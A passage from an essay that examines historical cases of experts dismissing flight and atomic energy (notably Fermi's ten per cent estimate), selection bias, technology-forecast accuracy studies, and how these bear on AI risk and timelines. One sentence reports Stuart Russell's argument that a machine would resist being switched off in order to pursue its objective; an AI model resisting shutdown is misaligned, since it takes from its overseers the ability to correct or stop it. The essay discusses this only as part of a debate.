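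The number therefore applied to the emission of neutrons, which an experiment could check. The chain reaction came afterwards, as a consequence. Later writers usually attach the ten per cent to the chain reaction itself. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay does this, and so does the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The arithmetic mostly excuses them:

P(chain reaction) = P(neutrons) × P(chain reaction, given neutrons) ≤ 0.1.

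If Fermi put the chance of neutron emission at ten per cent, he can't have put the chance of a chain reaction any higher. But the paraphrase makes a guess about one measurement sound like a judgement on a whole technology, and it leaves out that Fermi was about to make the measurement. Anderson's notebook for 29 January lists the experiments Fermi wanted to start right away.

Evidence against the estimate came about five weeks later. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on the afternoon of 3 March he and Zinn, a Columbia physicist, saw the neutrons. Fermi and Anderson also found them with a different experiment, but Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published first.

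Even then, Weart says, a chain reaction looked only barely possible. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, so at least half of all neutrons would have to cause another fission. The true figure is about 2.5, which lowers the requirement to 40 per cent. But most of the uranium in any sample absorbs neutrons without splitting. Szilard and Fermi first tried slowing the neutrons with water, which absorbed too many. In July 1939 Szilard worked out that graphite looked more promising, but it had to be extremely pure, and the government's first $6,000 didn't reach Columbia until early 1940.

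The supplement praises Fermi for joining Szilard's "tiny conspiracy" of silence while still a sceptic. But according to Szilard, Fermi agreed to delay publication in mid-March, after he had seen the neutrons, because Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. When the French paper appeared a few days later, Fermi insisted that secrecy was pointless. The head of his department eventually agreed, and both Columbia papers came out on 15 April. Physicists didn't keep their results properly secret until the following year.

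### Was ten per cent a reasonable number?

In 2013, Yudkowsky criticised Fermi's estimate of ten per cent, saying that as far as he knew it had no physical basis. No laboratory had yet produced a chain reaction, but he argued that this was no evidence against one, because nobody would have expected one by then even if it was possible. He thought that known physics already pointed towards a chain reaction, and that only some new fact could have shown it to be impossible. He suspected that Fermi was playing the part of a doubtful senior scientist, and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. He allowed that he might be unfair to Fermi, who was famous for his estimates.

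Several readers defended Fermi. Their best point was that nobody had yet observed secondary neutrons, so a working chain reaction also depended on a fact not yet established. Anderson, who was there, agrees that "Nothing known then guaranteed the emission of neutrons." Others pointed out that uranium ore doesn't blow up, so fission doesn't spread through natural uranium by itself. Yudkowsky answered that people can create conditions that don't occur in nature, and that among the many unstable elements some ought to need only a small push. One reader replied that only three heavy isotopes are common enough to try, and only one of them, uranium-235, will sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium.

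The 2025 supplement answers these defences in a footnote. It argues that since Fermi was wrong, such arguments show that people can always find equally plausible ones against things that are true. It adds that the Earth's survival is weak evidence against reactors, since engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't.

The second part of the footnote is right. Rutherford had comforted Smithells with the same argument, and it fails for the same reason. The first part is weaker, because it judges an estimate by the outcome. Events that a good forecaster gives a ten per cent chance should still happen about one time in ten. If Szilard's "very likely" meant 80 per cent, the discovery of the neutrons favours his estimate over Fermi's ten per cent by eight to one. This is some evidence that Szilard's judgment was better, but it comes from only one trial.

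The physics suggests that Fermi's number was too low but not baseless. He knew that the fragments would have a large excess of neutrons, and had said so in Washington. But nuclei can also reduce such an excess without emitting neutrons, through beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. Fermi had won his Nobel Prize partly for making dozens of new radioactive substances, most of which decayed in this way, so he had some reason to expect that uranium fragments would do the same. Even so, he was very confident in putting the odds at nine to one against, given that he had just raised the possibility in public and hadn't run the experiment.

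The story also comes only from Szilard, who recorded it on tape many years later. It makes him look better than Fermi, and the two had fallen out long before the recording. Fermi may have estimated his ten per cent carefully or picked it to end an awkward conversation.

Szilard saw the disagreement as one about how to be conservative, not about odds. He said Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. He reasoned the same way about graphite. Anderson recalls that Szilard had no hard evidence it would work, but argued that it would be too risky to assume otherwise. Szilard was often right, but this is a rule for deciding what to do, and following it would have meant taking precautions over beryllium as well. Rabi's reply is the soundest part of the exchange, because it holds even if Fermi's number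 was exactly right.

Fermi was slower to believe in a bomb than in a reactor. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, writes that until about 1941 he didn't think a bomb could be built. Bohr and the French physicists had similar doubts in 1939, and Weart says they were right about the bomb people then pictured, several tons of natural uranium. Both kinds of bomb that the United States later built used material that nobody had separated or made in 1939.

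According to the supplement, Fermi remained a sceptic almost until his reactor ran, but this doesn't fit Anderson's memory. When other Columbia physicists turned to separating out uranium-235, Fermi told Anderson to stick with natural uranium: "We'll be the first to make the chain reaction." He half-seriously promised that Anderson might one day be president of the Uranium Company of America.

This also makes it harder to accept the story that in 1940 Fermi still thought atomic power was fifty years away. Yudkowsky was telling it from memory in 2013, and by 2017 he had lost the reference. Fermi could have believed both, since a reactor can run without producing useful power. But the fifty-year estimate shouldn't be used in the argument until someone finds its source.

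## Is it fair to argue from these cases to AI?

Even if everyone quoted Newcomb, Wilbur Wright and Fermi accurately, critics could still complain of selection bias. People remember these cases because the sceptics turned out to be wrong, and they rarely quote scientists who correctly said that a machine wouldn't work.

There have been many such scientists. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists dismissed the claim, other laboratories failed to repeat the result, and nobody has got useful power from it. In the late 1990s a Texas physicist, Carl Collins, reported that X-rays from a dental machine could make a form of hafnium release its stored nuclear energy early, and the US Defense Department took an interest in a hafnium bomb. A team at Argonne National Laboratory tried a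 much stronger X-ray source and saw no effect.

Other technologies are late. Since the middle of the last century, people have kept predicting that commercial fusion power was about thirty years away. Its advocates blame the delay on governments withdrawing funding. In the same 2013 post in which he criticised Fermi's ten per cent estimate, Yudkowsky defended molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of machines that build things atom by atom. He wrote that known physics implied it ought to work, and that if it didn't, people would have learned something new about physics. Nobody has built these machines, though they may still be possible. He had used the same reasoning about the chain reaction, and it doesn't show whether a technology will take six years or sixty.

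AI has a history of taking longer than predicted. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Users of the forum MetaFilter discussed Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay in a thread also called *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). One wrote that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. Another complained that Yudkowsky offered a couple of anecdotes with "no discussion at all of how typical or not this actually is". A third recalled that people in the field had made the opposite mistake around 2000, when they doubted that a program would beat even a competent Go player within decades. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

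Two popular science writers warned in the 1970s against assuming that an idea is right because it has been dismissed. Carl Sagan wrote that people laughed at Columbus, at Robert Fulton's steamboat and at the Wright brothers, and added, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Isaac Asimov proposed a corollary to Clarke's law, that when the public fervently supports an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

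Sagan's joke applies to AI, but Asimov's corollary fits badly because it concerns cases where the experts are the sceptics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared specialists with "superforecasters", generalists with good forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

Ord has a better reply to the charge that these cases were cherry-picked. He concedes that many promised technologies came late or never, and claims only that technologies arrive earlier than expected often enough to matter. A few examples can't show how often that happens.

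### How much a dismissal should count

Some invented figures show what depends on the rate. Take 1,000 proposed technologies, of which 200 are feasible, so that each starts with a 20 per cent chance. Suppose experts dismiss 90 per cent of the infeasible ones. If they also dismiss half of the feasible ones, then

P(feasible | dismissed) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12.

| | Experts dismiss 50% of feasible ideas | Experts dismiss 5% of feasible ideas |
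|---|---|---|
| Feasible ideas dismissed | 100 | 10 |
| Infeasible ideas dismissed | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a dismissed idea is feasible | about 12% | about 1.4% |

A dismissal by the first set of experts only lowers the chance that a technology is feasible from 20 to 12 per cent. A dismissal by the second set lowers it to 1.4 per cent, and anyone who ignored them would usually be wrong. Yet even the second set dismissed ten feasible technologies, enough to fill a chapter with examples of expert error. The stories about flight and atomic energy show that experts sometimes dismiss feasible ideas, but not whether they dismiss nearer 5 per cent of them or 50.

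Ord could answer that even 1.4 per cent is too high if the technology might kill everyone. That may be right, but then the argument depends mainly on the size of the stakes, and the history adds little.

Selection also affects forecasts of dates. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that somebody rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Similarly, if a technology has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years, every year until it arrives. The chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. So if a hundred sensible people each forecast "fifty years" for a different technology of this kind, about four will see it arrive within two years, as Wilbur Wright did, and people will quote those four forecasts.

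This partly excuses Wilbur, but it also supports Yudkowsky's argument, because a person who hears "fifty years" and plans as if nothing will happen before then has ignored the 4 per cent. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along, and that nobody could tell them apart from the others.

### How technology forecasts have turned out

Researchers have checked many old forecasts, but most of those forecasts predicted that something would happen. These checks can't give the rate in the table, but they show how well people predict future events.

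Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as right if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the time it looked ahead, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. By this measure, about 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years were right, and only 14 per cent of longer ones. Forecasts were too early as often as they were too late. Events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened eventually, but quantitative forecasts were more often right about the date. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

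A larger study by one of the same authors, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, including 128 about technology, of which 37 per cent were right. The errors were again too early about as often as too late. Only 10 of the 61 forecasts that came from asking experts were right, and nearly all of those 61 were in a 1964 report by the RAND Corporation. That is 16 per cent, while Mullins estimated that random guesses would have been right 21 per cent of the time, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

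Nineteen of the experts' forecasts had come true closely enough for Mullins to include them in her timing figures, and these events arrived on average about six years sooner than the experts had said, which resembles Wilbur Wright's error. But roughly two-thirds of the experts' forecasts hadn't come true at all, and an event that hasn't happened has no date to compare with the forecast. People who argue from flight and atomic energy look only at technologies that arrived, and on that basis the experts seem too cautious. The full list of forecasts makes them look much too hopeful.

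Famous futurists have been too optimistic as well. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked eight experts to mark the list, and Muehlhauser (2017) reports that the experts judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate, although Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of them. The experts rated the business use of computers among the most accurate forecasts and human hibernation among the least. About half of Clarke's own predictions came true, according to the blog Cold Takes.

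Forecasters did better in two studies. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Albright put Kahn and Wiener's accuracy in computing and communication at about 80 per cent, against 50 per cent or less in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), ten senior US Army scientists assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high. This test was easier, though, because a technology could pass by working in a qualified prototype anywhere in the world, and Kott and Perconti had left out the vaguest predictions.

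Forecasts of AGI have the added problem that they depend on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave even odds in 121 years. Others were asked the same about every *task*, and their combined forecast gave even odds in 44 years. A reader suggested that the first group had just given dates for a series of single occupations and felt obliged to put "all of them" later. Even if that explains the gap, neither number seems to be based on much of a model.

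### Feasibility is not danger

A critic can accept that Newcomb and Rutherford were wrong to dismiss flight and atomic energy and still not fear AI. Aircraft and reactors worked without destroying the people who built them. Both have killed many people in war and accidents, but neither pursued aims of its own, as people fear AI might.

Atomic physics had one fear of total destruction, which proved groundless. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat and burning the whole atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculation. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained that the reaction would die out because hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They added that the argument was complex, that its experimental basis was thin,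 and that more work was highly desirable. Three bombs had already exploded in 1945 without igniting the atmosphere.

This counts against the view that outlandish fears tend to come true. It also counts against the absurdity objection, since the physicists did the calculations instead of dismissing the idea as absurd. Ord compares their work with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would take no part in the reaction. He treats this as a warning about how far to trust such calculations when everyone's life depends on them.

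Experts have also wrongly dismissed a danger. In his blog post *Don't Worry*, the researcher Anders Sandberg discusses a 1940 Scientific American article that told readers not to fear nuclear explosions. French physicists had found that a chain reaction in a mass of uranium under water soon died out, and the article reported that most scientists thought this was very likely true in general. Sandberg points out that engineers can change the conditions, as they soon did to build reactors and bombs. He sees the same mistake in claims that AI will stay safe because today's systems are unreliable.

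The 1940 article is a closer parallel to the argument about AI than Newcomb's essay is, because the article was about harm. But it is still only one case, and it has the same selection problem.

Russell used the Rutherford story only to get his arguments a hearing, not as proof of a catastrophe. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he also argued that a machine would resist being switched off whatever its objective, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The Wright brothers' history is not evidence for or against that argument.

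### Histories of false alarms

Critics of AI alarm prefer cases in which people panicked about a new machine and nothing terrible happened. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who compared fear of killer robots with weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. A MetaFilter reader compared work on AI risk to work in the age of steam on preventing miscarriages in women who travelled faster than 15 miles an hour. Lanier sees predictions of superintelligence as a version of the old religious expectation of an end of days, after which a supreme being runs the world.

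Etzioni's example is weaker than it looks. The story about the shoes is probably a legend, and the English handloom weavers were right to fear for their living, since their wages collapsed. Russell replies that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who both worried about intelligent machines, were hardly afraid of technology, and that nobody calls a nuclear engineer a Luddite for wanting to control a reactor. He also mocks the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have.

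These histories of false alarms have the same fault as the stories about flight, because people choose them for how they ended. They leave out the alarms that were right, and they may count some dangers as imaginary when people prevented them by acting in time. Lanier makes one point that doesn't depend on a chosen case, which is that accelerating towards a goal doesn't show you will reach it soon if you don't know how far away it is. Yudkowsky would agree that the distance is unknown, but he concludes that it might be short.

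### Do people need a fire alarm?

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, criticizes a different part of the case in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She agrees that embarrassment makes people slow to react to danger, but disputes that they need an agreed signal before they act, or that they are waiting for one.

Grace starts with real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, but people sitting with calm actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a vest told them to. Grace thinks alarms mostly work by waking people up, by carrying the authority of an institution, or by giving nervous people a reason to act that they can cite instead of their own fear. With AI, people can have such a reason without any single dramatic event.

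She argues that concern grows gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish. She cites the ozone layer, where a small group's worries led to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences and then to bans on the chemicals responsible. She also cites the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, which began with a few worried scientists and faced opposition to the end.

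Yudkowsky treats the lack of an alarm as a reason to act now. But Grace thinks people who have looked at the evidence and found it weak should look again, allowing for their own embarrassment, rather than act merely because no alarm is coming.

One reader answered that there is little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrives, and pointed to covid. The ozone case is mixed too, because governments agreed the main treaty in 1987, two years after scientists had given an unusually clear warning by reporting a hole over Antarctica.

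### The record since 2017

The nine years since Yudkowsky's essay offer a test of both views. The panel he questioned made better predictions than his account suggests. Asked about the next two years, one expert said that no robot would put away the dishes without breaking them, and another said that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Both were right, though the second only just, because programs reached about 90 per cent in 2019, within a year after the deadline. So experts could forecast AI when the question was narrow and the date was near.

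Over longer periods, forecasters have mostly been too cautious about AI progress. Some questions in the 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues have since been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

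Experts have also overestimated how quickly technology would advance. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He said hospitals should therefore stop training radiologists, but hospitals have continued to train them.

The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars as milestones that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has reached them all, but few people saw them that way. The explainer allows that ChatGPT, released in 2022, was somewhat like an alarm. Yudkowsky had written that leading researchers would believe AGI was imminent when AI impressed them in conversation, which he equated with AGI having already arrived. But AI could converse fluently before AGI arrived, and people still argue about how much that means.

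But people haven't ignored the risk from AI either. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, notes that US senators held a forum on "doomsday scenarios" and that the UN Secretary-General acknowledged the researchers' warnings. Many Americans also tell pollsters that they are worried about AI, though this takes almost no effort, whereas the students in the smoke experiment had to get up and leave to act on their concern. Still, Yudkowsky had expected people to keep thinking roughly as they did in 2017 until very near the end. Unless the end is now very near, Grace's picture of slowly rising concern fits better.

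Of the four conclusions people draw from the old cases, the one about present difficulty has gained the most support from this record. The claim about warning has partly held up. There has been no agreed signal, and four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly moved specialists and superforecasters towards each other. But there have also been many disputed warnings, and they have changed many minds. The record gives some support to the claim that dismissing a technology doesn't show it is impossible, though AI's successes on particular tasks don't establish that every remaining obstacle to AGI will be overcome.

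The feats and the polls do not change the case for preparing early, which depends on how likely the harm is and how long the safety work would take. There are now fewer people to answer with the historical argument, because many experts warn of the danger. Their warnings also need checking, particularly when they include dates.
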